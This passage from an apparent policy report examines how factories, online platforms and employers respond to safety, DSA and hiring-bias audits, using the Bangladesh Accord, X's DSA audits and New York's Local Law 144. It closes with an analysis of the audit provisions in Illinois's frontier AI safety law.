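2. The owner and the brands wrote a corrective action plan, with a date for each repair and a plan to pay for it. Once the Accord's chief safety inspector had approved it, the Accord published it with the inspection reports.
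3. Engineers returned every three or four months. They made up to 500 follow-up visits a month and updated the published plan afterwards.
4. If a factory fell too far behind, the Accord sent it a notice. If that failed, the brands sent a warning letter, and the Accord met the owner and the brands to agree on measures, dates and financial support.
5. If the owner still did too little, all the signatory brands had to stop buying from all of that owner's factories.

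By April 2017 the Accord had started this escalation against 578 suppliers. Of these, 192 had done enough to leave the procedure, 71 had lost their Accord customers, and 315 were still at the notice or warning stage.

The Accord's plans started from the inspectors' findings, whereas the British energy plans contain only the measures that a firm chooses. A factory therefore could not raise its completion rate by promising little. The Accord's engineers also checked repairs that owners had reported as finished, and found that about 23% were missing or inadequate.

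A hypothetical factory shows how the threat of losing customers and the financial help worked together. Suppose its repairs would cost $400,000 and save it nothing, and that it makes a profit of $300,000 a year from Accord brands. At a hurdle rate of 50%, ten years of that profit are worth about $590,000 today. The owner will make the repairs only if he thinks that refusing carries at least a 68% chance of losing those customers. If the brands pay three quarters of the cost, a 17% chance is enough. The threat is weaker if the owner can easily find other buyers, because he would lose less profit.

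### The Accord's results

The figures for April 2017 show that factories did not repair all types of hazard equally quickly.

| Hazards found at first inspections | Findings | Repair confirmed by an engineer | Confirmed, or reported by the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 34,732 | 83% | 89% |
| Fire | 33,833 | 59% | 72% |
| Structural | 20,099 | 44% | 58% |
| All | 88,664 | 65% | 75% |

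The Accord's own headline figure of 77% was an average across factories and included reported repairs as well as confirmed ones. Whether to use 65% or 77% depends on whether one accepts reported repairs without confirmation.

Structural repairs were slow partly because many factories first had to commission a detailed engineering assessment, and few local engineers had the necessary experience. The threat of losing customers could not fix that shortage. An assessment usually needed four to six rounds of review, and by April 2017 the Accord had approved 578 of the 1,279 that factories had submitted.

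In April 2017, 1,360 factories were behind schedule and only 39 were on time, though the Accord counted a factory as late if it missed a single deadline. Nine in ten of the late factories had finished at least half of their repairs.

The headline rate rose to 81% by November 2017 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* page on the Accord's next reports) and to 84% by April 2018 (Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*). A year later it was 89%, but more than half of the factories still lacked adequate fire alarm and detection systems, and 40% were still completing structural work. The invented company in section one similarly carried out most of its minor recommendations before its major ones.

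In June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's staff and inspections. According to its *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2021), more than 1,000 of 1,682 factories were still behind schedule.

The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) states that engineers had confirmed 81% of repairs by June 2026, and that the share was 88% when repairs reported by factories were included. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page, which covers 1,766 factories, also gives an average of 81% for September 2026, the latest available. The Accord's governing committee changed the calculation method in January 2026, so these figures do not show a decline from 89%. The closest comparison is between 89% and 88%, which suggests that the rate has hardly changed in seven years. However, new factories kept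 joining with their own lists of hazards, which held the average down.

By June 2026, engineers had recorded 95,912 hazards at first inspections and another 60,413 on later visits. Some of the later ones had arisen since the first inspection, and others had been missed by a first inspection that was short and limited in scope. If the engineers had checked only the original list, they would have missed more than a third of the known hazards.

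In the newer boiler inspections, factories had reported or completed 73% of repairs by June 2026, but the Council had confirmed only 13%, partly because its regular follow-up visits for boilers began in June 2025. It gave priority to 641 boilers with critical defects. Of these, 51% had confirmed repairs, 36% were temporarily out of use and 13% were permanently out of use. Shutting down dangerous equipment until it is repaired protects workers even while the implementation rate is low.

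### The Alliance and the government programme

A group of North American companies set up their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, instead of joining the Accord. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published its progress and dropped suppliers that did too little. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Alliance tracks progress in third annual report* quotes the Alliance's chair, Ellen Tauscher, as promising that by July 2018 every factory would either have finished its high-priority repairs or been dropped.

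Alliance factories had completed 63% of their repairs in 2016, but only 55% of the high-priority ones, which were often the most expensive, according to The Daily Star's *63pc repair works complete in Alliance factories*. The overall figure reached 72% in April 2017, Just Style reported. In its final report in November 2018, the Alliance reported that 93% of all repairs and 90% of those most critical to safety were complete, according to The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018).

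It had also dropped 178 factories for lack of progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and no longer counted their unfinished repairs. If the dropped factories had made up a fifth of the total and finished half of their repairs, including them would lower the rate from 93% to about 84%. The Accord's figures had the same bias, but it had dropped a smaller share of its factories by 2017.

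Factories outside both schemes came under a government programme. In Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Government's Safety Inspection Agencies Not Ready to Take Over Accord's Work* (2019), four labour rights groups compared its results with the Accord's. Officials claimed that between 29% and 37% of the repairs were complete, but one of their own databases showed 346 of 400 factories below 20%. The groups were not neutral, since they had signed the Accord as witnesses and wanted it to continue, but they relied largely on government data. Just Style later reported that the programme had reached 48% by July 2021.

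The government programme differed in several ways. It had no brands to threaten its factories, it published no follow-up inspection reports, its escalation procedure was still a draft in 2019, and its factories may have been poorer to begin with.

### Who paid for the repairs

Factory owners paid for repairs that protected their workers and the brands' reputations, while the brands could press for low prices. To address this split incentive, the Accord required brands to ensure that repairs were financially feasible. Brands also paid fees of up to $500,000 a year each, which funded inspections and training. Some brands also lent money to factories or offered longer contracts, according to PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*.

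The Accord could not tell how much help the factories received. Brands had officially reported assistance in only 58 cases by April 2017. Both the unions and the companies on its governing committee thought the true number was higher, but they disagreed on whether a lack of money was a major cause of delay. In 2017 the Accord started a fund to support factories directly. One owner, quoted on the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* page, said the Accord had paid 75% of the cost of a fire detection and protection system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The organisation chose that testimonial, so it shows that such help was possible but not how common it was.

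Workers may have borne some of the cost. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to study what happened after Rana Plaza. Working conditions improved, according to a summary of the study, but by 2016 women's wages were about 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. The economists attribute this to employers recovering the cost of better conditions by paying less. The study covers all the changes of that period, including a higher minimum wage, so the loss can't be attributed to the Accord.

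### Gaps in coverage, and an experiment

Researchers at NYU's Stern School of Business (2017) estimated that the Accord and the Alliance covered about 63% of the workers who made garments for export, but less than a third of the factories. Smaller factories, many of which do not deal with the brands directly, were the most likely to be left out.

Dangerous factories could stay open after losing their Accord customers, because only the government could close them. The Clean Clothes Campaign and its partners found that half of the 114 unsafe factories the Accord had dropped were still open in 2019. The Alliance had dropped a factory called Anzir Apparels over lack of progress on hazards that included poor alarms and exits. The factory closed in 2016, reopened, and caught fire in March 2019.

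No randomised trial has tested whether the Accord made factories repair hazards. The closest evidence is Laura Boudreau's experiment on another safety duty, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). She worked with 29 clothing buyers that agreed to enforce a Bangladeshi law requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and randomly chose 41 of 84 factories for enforcement.

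Enforcement by the buyers improved compliance and some measures of physical safety, with no significant loss of efficiency. Boudreau also found that the gains came from well-managed factories, while workers at poorly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs. The experiment shows that pressure from customers can change what a factory does, but that some factories lack the management to respond. A committee costs far less than a sprinkler system, so buyers might have less success with expensive repairs unless they help to pay.

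### Comparing the three systems

| | GAO | Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Public database of recommendations | Findings confidential until the bank had failed | Reports, repair plans and progress published for each factory |
| Re-inspection | Usually a yearly check with the agency | Examinations and regular monitoring | A visit every three or four months |
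| Deadline | None that binds the agency | Varied with the finding | A date for each repair, often missed |
| Sanction | A letter to the head of the agency | Lower rating, then enforcement, which came too late | Loss of all signatory customers, imposed on 71 suppliers by April 2017 |
| Finance | None from GAO | The bank pays | Brands had to make repairs financially feasible |
| Result | 77% implemented after five years | 31 findings open, 15 of them for over a year | 89% confirmed or reported by April 2019 |

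These three cases cannot show which feature matters most. The Accord combined frequent visits, publicity, sanctions and financial help, and any or all of them could explain its rate. The results also measure different things. GAO's figure covers advice that is five years old, the Accord's includes repairs that no engineer had checked, and Silicon Valley Bank is a single bank that failed. A government department, a bank and a garment factory also have very different reasons to act.

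The cases give some reason to doubt that legal power is enough. The Federal Reserve had the strongest powers but was slow to use them, while GAO does fairly well with almost none. A sanction seems to need a clear rule for when it applies, because supervisors who have to build a new case at each step can delay the decision until it no longer matters. The Accord's written procedure left less room for delay, but most factories still ran late, and 315 suppliers were still in the early stages in 2017.

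## Mandatory audits of online platforms and hiring software

The closest working precedents for audits of frontier AI developers are two laws that already require yearly audits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job applicants. Under the DSA, platforms must implement their auditor's recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so. Anyone can therefore read a company's response to each recommendation, whereas the reasons British firms give under ESOS, the UK's energy audit scheme, will be confidential.

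### What Article 37 requires

The DSA governs how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and *recommender systems*, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users a month in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services by name, so companies cannot exempt themselves.

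Under Article 37, each designated service must have an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The process has five steps.

1. The platform chooses its auditor. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year, and its fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The auditor grades the platform on each duty in the law. "Positive" means that the platform complies, "positive with comments" that it complies but should improve something, and "negative" that it does not comply.
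3. For any grade below positive, the auditor makes *operational recommendations*, which are specific measures for achieving compliance, and may suggest a timeframe.
4. Within a month, the platform adopts an *audit implementation report*, which sets out what it has done or will do about each recommendation. If it refuses one, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measure.
5. The platform sends both reports to the Commission and publishes them, though it may remove confidential details.

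The platform chooses and pays its own auditor, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Article 37 also does not require the Commission to accept or reject a platform's reasons for refusing a recommendation. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover for breaking the law, but refusing a recommendation carries no separate penalty. In the decision rule, a recommendation raises the expected penalty mainly by showing the Commission where to look for violations.

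### Two rounds of mostly negative grades

In the 2024 round, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about 18 of 19 services, all except Wikipedia, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). In 2025, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, notes that two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025. Third-round reports are due in late 2026. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, that round also covers the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

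These totals make the platforms look worse than most of the detailed grades do, because a single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers five services that the accounting firm EY audited on 352 duties in total. EY found that they complied with 331, or 94%. It gave negative grades on the other 21 and a negative overall opinion to all five services.

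EY's threshold for a negative grade was fairly strict. A service failed a duty if its controls worked for less than 95% of the period, or if EY found an error rate above 5%. EY checked 30 decisions in which Google Maps, Google Play or Google Shopping had rejected a complaint about illegal content. In two of them, or 6.7%, the service had not told the person how to challenge the decision, so all three services received a negative grade. Google objects that the rule does not give an accurate view of compliance, because a negative grade may reflect an isolated event or a problem it has already fixed. That is a fair criticism of the overall opinion, but less so of the individual grades.

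The auditors were more lenient on the duties that matter most for safety. Articles 34 and 35 require a platform to identify and reduce the *systemic risks* its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. These duties resemble a frontier developer's safety framework, because the company assesses its own dangers and chooses its own safeguards. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, John Albert of the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, compared all 19 audits from 2024. He reports that X (formerly Twitter) was the only company to receive a negative grade on these two articles. Most of the other grades were positive or positive with comments.

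Albert describes the recommendations on these articles as generally vague and procedural. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact, and the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not say that a company should have assessed any particular feature, which would have required them to decide for themselves what counts as a critical impact.

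### Duties that auditors did not judge

Meta (2024) reported that it had already dealt with two of its five findings from the first round. The other three were requests for more detail in its transparency reports. EY had reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the assessment of systemic risks and the protection of children, so the small number of findings is not clear evidence that Meta complied.

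EY gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating Facebook over them and might have had evidence that EY had not seen. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's duties. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which both firms belong, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suggests that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

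Daniel Holznagel, who reviewed most of the reports from 2024, argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows an auditor to skip a duty under investigation. EY also wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY could not blame the gaps on a lack of access.

The auditors have some reason to be cautious, since an auditor who approves a platform shortly before the Commission fines it will look careless. But an auditor can grade the evidence it has seen and state that limit, as FTI Consulting did when it audited X. Its *Independent Audit* (2024) states that the audit does not prejudge any EU proceedings. The firm graded X on several duties that the Commission was investigating. It did not grade other duties where it had too little evidence, such as handling reports of illegal content in a timely and objective way.

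The auditors also differed in how they treated algorithms and interpreted the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, so EY often checked Facebook against Meta's own definitions. The DSA, for instance, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to offenders. An auditor who accepts such definitions is testing whether the company follows its own rules, as an Illinois auditor may do with a safety framework.

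In its audit of YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. The DSA relies mainly on Articles 34 and 35 to reduce harm from recommender systems, so this exclusion removes much of their value. FTI, by contrast, graded X's risk assessment negative, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems contribute to the risks, and recommended a full assessment of each one. EY's recommendations to Google on the same article were about documentation. X may have been less compliant than Google, as Holznagel concedes, so the gap between the grades does not measure how much the auditors differed. Measuring that would require two auditors to examine the same platform.

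### How X and Google answered their auditors

X's auditor made no recommendations in 2025, so the table below takes X's replies only from its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). The table counts each finding once, by how the company replied, except that a finding that applies to several Google services counts once for each service. Google's figures exclude 16 findings that it had fixed before EY finished, for which EY made no recommendation, and two findings on a separate code against hate speech.

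| The company's reply | X, 2024 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, by the company's own account | 5 | 8 |
| Partly carried out | 1 | 15 |
| Promised | 15 | 3 |
| Under consideration, or no clear commitment | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 12 | 0 |
| Total findings | 37 | 31 |

Some replies are hard to classify, and another reader might classify one or two differently. Fifteen of Google's 31 findings are the same three findings on risk assessment and mitigation, repeated for five services.

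X carried out or promised 21 of the 37 recommendations, or 57%. Google carried out or promised 26 of 31, or 84%. Google had more time, because EY's examination covered the period up to 31 May 2025 and its report came on 27 August, whereas FTI examined X until four days before reporting.

Both companies accepted recommendations that were specific and easy to carry out. Google Play restored a menu option for reporting illegal e-books and audiobooks, which it had switched off by mistake. X promised to label reports from *trusted flaggers* so that its staff could recognise them. Platforms must give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content.

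Google did not refuse any recommendation outright, but some of its replies leave it free to do nothing. The menu for reporting illegal content on YouTube's desktop site did not work for people without a YouTube channel, and EY suggested that YouTube consider making it work for everyone who uses the site. YouTube replied that it would decide how far a change was "necessary and appropriate", since these users could fill in a form in its help centre instead. It is unclear whether this was a polite refusal, and a company can easily satisfy a recommendation to "consider" a change without making one.

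Google's progress on its first audit is more convincing because there is better evidence for it than the company's own account. EY confirmed in the second audit that Google had fully fixed 11 negative findings, nine of them related to the first audit. Three of the eight findings in the top row of the table concern a late response by Maps, Play and Shopping to a trusted flagger. Google fixed the technical fault behind it, but was still reviewing the wider process that EY had told it to improve.

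X gave reasons for all 12 of its refusals:

- In five cases, it argued that it already did enough. FTI wanted X to email advertisers when it restricted their advertisements. X replied that the law does not require an email and that advertisers check its advertising tool often anyway.
- In five cases, it said that it would wait for the Commission to finish its investigation. FTI's advice to assess the risks of each recommender system was one of these.
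- In two cases, it said that it would wait for the Commission's guidance on protecting children.

Some of the refusals are reasonable. FTI wanted strong age checks, partly because children could easily lie about their age. X answered that children were a very small share of its users. It added that the standard FTI cited allows companies to collect more personal data, while the DSA does not require platforms to do so to identify minors. A company that carried out every recommendation might have had to undo this one. FTI conceded that its advice on content that may be illegal in several countries would conflict with other duties, and suggested that the Commission and the platforms discuss it.

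Other replies fit the prediction that firms learn which explanations work and then reuse them. X gave the same justification, word for word, for four of the five refusals that cited the investigation. In three other refusals, it noted that FTI's grade was positive. The middle grade was supposed to prompt improvements, but X used it to justify changing nothing. None of the 12 refusals mentions money or staff time, which may well have been among X's real reasons but are riskier to publish than a legal argument.

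The decision rule also predicts that firms will readily accept recommendations about documents. For the duties that FTI graded negative, X accepted the recommendations on its transparency reports, with one change of method. It refused those on protecting children and on assessing and reducing systemic risks. The refused recommendations would have cost more and mostly benefited other people. X's responses support the prediction, but they are weak evidence because they come from only one company.

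### X changes its auditor

For the 2025 audit, X replaced FTI with BDO, another accounting firm. X (2025) shows how different the result was.

| | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that X had to answer | 37 | 10 |
| Findings with a recommendation | 37 | 0 |
| Duties with no opinion because of the Commission's investigation | 0 | 10 |

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and followed the group's advice. BDO gave no opinion on ten duties, including the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. X's ten entries, which cover 14 smaller duties, are all graded "positive with comments". For each of these, BDO judged only the design of X's procedures, because X did not have to use them during the period. X pointed out that its overall grade would have been "positive with comments" without the ten missing opinions.

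X's implementation rate for 2025 is therefore undefined, because it had no recommendations to implement. A regulator that ranked companies by the number of recommendations they had not implemented would have put X among the best.

X may have improved between the two audits. Most of the measures it promised in 2024 had deadlines before the end of September 2025, and BDO found no fault with X on duties that FTI had graded negative, such as transparency reporting. But BDO may also have been more lenient than FTI. FTI graded X negative on the protection of children and X refused the remedy, yet X's 2025 report lists no comment from BDO on the subject and describes no change of practice. X also had no obligation to report whether it had kept its 2024 promises, because an implementation report only has to cover the latest audit. A new auditor can check the old promises, but the platform loses the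 auditor who knows why each recommendation was made.

Albert argues that X replaced a critical auditor, FTI, with BDO, which it could expect to withhold its opinions. X's own reports confirm much of his account, showing that X refused FTI's main recommendations on systemic risk and that BDO withheld its opinion on the same duties. His claim that X "simply ignored" FTI's recommendations is too strong if it refers to the whole audit, since X accepted more than half of them. X also said it had acted on two smaller points about risk assessment by finishing the 2024 assessment on time and keeping the supporting documents.

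X did not give a reason for the change in its reports, and FTI may have chosen not to continue. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. However, of the 19 companies and services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and X moved from the most critical firm to a more cautious one. Whatever X's motive, other auditors may conclude that they could lose a client by writing a harsh report.

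Requiring platforms to give a reason for changing auditors would make such changes easier to judge. Another option is to make the new auditor report on every recommendation from the previous year, including those the platform refused.

### The fine on X and the auditor's findings

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. It was the first decision that a platform had broken that law (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* lists the DSA articles concerned, which can be compared with FTI's recommendations from 15 months earlier.

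| Breach found by the Commission | FTI's recommendation in 2024 | X's reply in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The paid "blue checkmark" deceives users (Article 25) | A repeatable process for spotting deceptive design in new products | Refused, pending the investigation |
| The public database of advertisements is not transparent or reliable enough (Article 39) | Easier searches, a smaller download, and full reasons for removing an advertisement | Refused, pending the investigation |
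| Researchers do not get proper access to public data (Article 40(12)) | None | None needed |

FTI had therefore raised much of the second matter. Its recommendation on the first concerned the same article but dealt with new products in general. FTI criticised the treatment of "verified" accounts, but its objection was that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for them. It made no recommendation on the third.

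FTI's audit was the harshest of the first DSA audits, but it was still more lenient than the Commission on at least one point. It graded X's database of advertisements "positive with comments", which means that X complied, and the Commission later found a breach. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, before FTI started work in March 2024, so the audit did not prompt it.

The Commission fined X for the breaches, not for refusing the recommendations. But X might have reduced the second breach by improving the database in 2024, and the Commission considered the duration of the breaches when it set the fine, so waiting carried a financial risk. It could still have been the cheaper choice. Suppose a measure costs €4 million and a company thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator will later demand something else. Acting now wastes €2 million on average. If acting now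 would lower any eventual fine by €10 million, and a fine seems only 10% likely, the expected saving is €1 million, so the company will wait.

The decision did not settle the main dispute, which was whether X had properly assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Commission was still investigating that question when it announced the fine, two years after the investigation began. X had said that it would follow the Commission's decision instead of FTI's advice, and it had followed neither during those two years.

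After the fine, X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 for the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for the database and for researchers' access. X has six months to carry it out and must then commission an independent audit of the changes. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X must "fully implement" any recommendations from this audit, so it can no longer refuse one and explain why.

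The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the plan insufficient because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X has to consider. The result of the new audit should arrive in early 2027 and will be the first test of a strict duty to implement audit recommendations under the DSA. This duty makes the choice of auditor more important, because if X has to carry out everything an auditor recommends, it has more to gain from one who recommends little.

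### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

Most of the problems with DSA audits arise after the auditor has started work, whereas many employers in New York City have apparently never published an audit.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

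The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women to the next round. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and it does not require the auditor to recommend anything or the employer to stop using a tool with a poor ratio. The law relies on publicity and the threat of lawsuits under other laws.

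*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined whether employers published their audits. The study's 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice telling candidates about the hiring software.

The 18 employers are 4.6% of the sample, but the compliance rate could be higher. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly, for example as a score that counts for more than any other criterion. Each employer decides whether its own software fits the definition. An employer whose recruiters also read every application can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. Compliance on this point could be anywhere from 4.6%, if all 391 employers used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 18 did. Outsiders cannot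 tell what the rate is, which is why the researchers call the result "null compliance".

Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer that gets a poor result can stop using the tool, or decide that the law does not cover it, and leave the audit unpublished. Published results are therefore likely to be better than results for hiring software in general.

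The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints and received only two in about two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). Rejected applicants who do not know that software scored their applications have no reason to complain, and those who do know may not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, about three quarters did not reach the right department.

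The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were only potential violations because the reviewers were also unsure which tools the law covers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the department's checks were too superficial.

The fines are also too unlikely to matter much. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. A full year of violations could cost about $550,000. If the chance that the city acts is one in a thousand, the expected fine is about $550, which is probably less than the cost of an audit.

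The DSA avoided this problem mainly because the Commission decides which platforms it covers and publishes the list. At least 23 of the 25 services that had to be audited in 2025 had published an audit by the end of the year, and anyone could check which had not. New York has no list of employers that use hiring software, so nobody can tell which ones are missing an audit. Illinois's threshold of 10^26 computing operations leaves a company less room for interpretation than the word "substantially" does, although usually only the developer knows exactly how many operations it used.

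## What AI audit laws require after the report is delivered

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a yearly disclosure statement. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, and the state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. A journalist who knows which companies train the largest models can see which are missing from the list. Nobody can do this for employers that use hiring software in New York City, which is part of the reason the city's hiring law has led to so few published audits.

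The audit requirement begins a year later. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* regulates who may do the audit and what the report must contain, but it requires very little of the developer after the report is delivered.

### The audit in Illinois

Section 10 of the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk (the Act's term for severe risk). The developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later, it must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these duties.

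The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act neither requires auditors to be licensed nor limits how many years a developer can use the same one. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still decide not to rehire an auditor because of its report.

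The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its own premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for documents about the security of model weights, but they make a back-check harder because a second auditor would have few working papers to compare with its own.

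The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each one and its rationale, and any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to run them and given those staff enough power;
- who did the audit, what methods and information they used, and how they handled conflicts of interest.

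Only the second item mentions recommendations, and it covers only the policies and processes that keep the developer in compliance. At the invented developer whose framework allowed 30 employees to copy the model weights, the auditor who found 140 accounts with copying rights could recommend that those rights expire after 90 days. An auditor who thought even 30 was too many would have no deviation to report. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but it does not set minimum thresholds. The Act does not forbid wider advice, so a conscientious auditor might still give it.

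### No duty to reply

A frontier developer in Illinois has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It does not have to respond to the recommendations, say which it accepts or set dates for carrying them out. By contrast, online platforms audited under the EU's Digital Services Act, including marketplaces, must write a response to the recommendations within a month and later publish it.

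The developer redacts the report itself. It may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It can most easily justify removing recommendations about the security of model weights. The decision rule predicts that developers will mostly carry out these recommendations, so the published reports might omit some of the best results. Under the Act, state officials who ask to see the report receive the redacted version. The Act also exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters presumably expected the state to obtain some, perhaps in a court case.

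Section 25 lists the violations that carry a civil penalty. A developer can be fined if it

1. fails to publish or send a required document;
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its framework;
3. fails to have the audit;
4. fails to report a critical safety incident;
5. fails to comply with its own framework.

Ignoring a recommendation is not on the list. The fifth item will often apply anyway, because the auditor's recommendations start from deviations and many deviations will breach the framework. The state could fine the invented developer for having 140 accounts where it had promised 30, but not for cutting the number to 30 by hand and refusing the expiry rule, even though the number would probably rise again.

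The second item could make developers cautious about replying voluntarily. A developer that announces it has carried out all 12 recommendations when it has finished only nine risks a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could avoid that risk by publishing no reply.

The next yearly audit provides some follow-up, since an auditor who finds the same deviation again must report it again. But the Act does not require the auditor to check last year's recommendations, and the developer may have changed auditors since then. Employees could also report that a recommendation was not implemented. The Act protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the state a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who reported that managers had decided not to act on a recommendation would be protected only if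 the case met one of those two tests.

### Closing a finding by changing the standard

A developer can also change its framework so that a finding no longer applies. Section 10(b) requires it to review the framework every year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

Suppose the developer with 140 accounts rewrites its framework to allow "up to 150 staff whose work requires access" to copy the weights, and publishes a paragraph explaining that its research teams have grown. The next auditor counts 140 accounts and finds no deviation, so the expiry rule has nothing to correct. Anyone tracking the recommendation could fairly record it as no longer applicable, even though the weights would be no harder to steal.

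This loophole has limits. The state could still penalize the developer for the months in which it broke the old version. The developer must also explain itself publicly, and its explanation will look weak if it comes a few weeks after a critical audit. The framework must still describe the developer's approach to all ten topics listed in the Act, including the security of unreleased weights, but the Act does not specify how strict the rules on each one must be.

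Some rewrites of a framework will be improvements. A framework from 2027 may require tests that researchers have since shown to be useless, and a developer that kept running them to please its auditor would waste experts' time. Developers change their frameworks for a mixture of reasons, as Anthropic did in 2026. An outsider reading a published justification often won't be able to tell whether the developer learned something new or wanted to avoid acting on a finding. An auditor could help by listing every change since the last audit that weakened a commitment and noting which of them followed a finding, though the Act does not require this.

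The penalty for breaching the framework also affects how developers write it. An auditor can check a limit of "no more than 30 named employees" by counting, while a promise of "access limited to staff with a business need" is almost impossible to break. A careful lawyer would recommend the second wording, and the law would then punish developers that made precise commitments more readily than those that made vague ones.

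### What the fines are worth

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The audit duty applies only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, but the leading developers earn far more. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025.

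| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion | Time OpenAI would take to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, first violation | 0.2% | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| $3 million, each later violation | 0.6% | 0.015% | 79 minutes |

In the example from the theory section, a developer would adopt a $5 million safeguard only if penalties and reputation made up a gap of $4 million a year. Even if the framework promised this safeguard and the state imposed the maximum penalty of $3 million every year, the developer would still save $1 million a year by leaving it out. With a 20% chance of a penalty each year, the expected cost would be $600,000 a year.

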